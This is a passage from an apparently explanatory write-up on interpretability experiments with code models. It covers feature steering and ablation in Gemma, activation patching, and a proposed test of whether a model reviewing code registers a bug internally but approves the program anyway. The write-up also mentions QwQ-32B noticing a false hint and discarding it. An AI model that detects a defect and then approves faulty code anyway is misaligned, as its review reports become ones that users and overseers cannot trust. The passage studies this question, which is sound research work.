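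Tahimic and Cheng used a different feature for their intervention. Strengthening it corrected 4.04% of the incorrect solutions and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At Gemma's original success rate, that would mean about 28 solutions gained and 44 lost per 1,000 problems. One of the corrected programs was supposed to count how often each character occurs in a string but had returned zero for every character.

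The researchers also altered the model so that it could no longer produce this feature's direction. This made 83.6% of the previously correct solutions wrong, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated feature. But the altered model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so the feature may be necessary for writing code in general. The effects on Gemma's output provide little evidence about how a model reads a bug already in the code.

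### Measuring the signal during a review

None of these interventions was tested on review verdicts. Templeton and colleagues changed a model's predictions of program output, and Tahimic and Cheng changed the code a model wrote. To connect the signals with missed defects, an experimenter would give a model correct and faulty versions of the same programs, with the same statement of purpose, and measure an error signal while the model judged them. If the signal for a missed defect were as weak as for correct code, the model probably didn't register the bug. If it were as strong as for faulty programs the model rejects, the model registered the bug but approved the program anyway.

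Strengthening the signal should then make the model reject some of the faulty code it had approved, without making it reject the correct versions too. The experimenter should also change unrelated features by the same amount, to check that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

Another way to intervene is activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of the model into another and so avoids setting a feature to a value that never occurs naturally. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* applies this method to code whose cues conflict with its behaviour. For `count_positive`, the experimenter could record the activity at `>=` in the faulty version and copy it to the same place in a run on the correct version. If the model then predicted 2 instead of 1 on [0, 3, -1], the copied activity would carry information about the faulty behaviour in a form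 the model uses. If the prediction stayed at 1, that information might still be somewhere else in the model.

The models in these studies are small or old, and none of the experiments tracked a signal through a long chain of written reasoning. A reasoning model may detect a bug only after tracing the code for several steps, so a measurement taken when the model first reads the buggy line could miss the signal. The written reasoning can also show that a model detected something and then discarded it, as QwQ-32B did with the false hint in *CodeCrash*.
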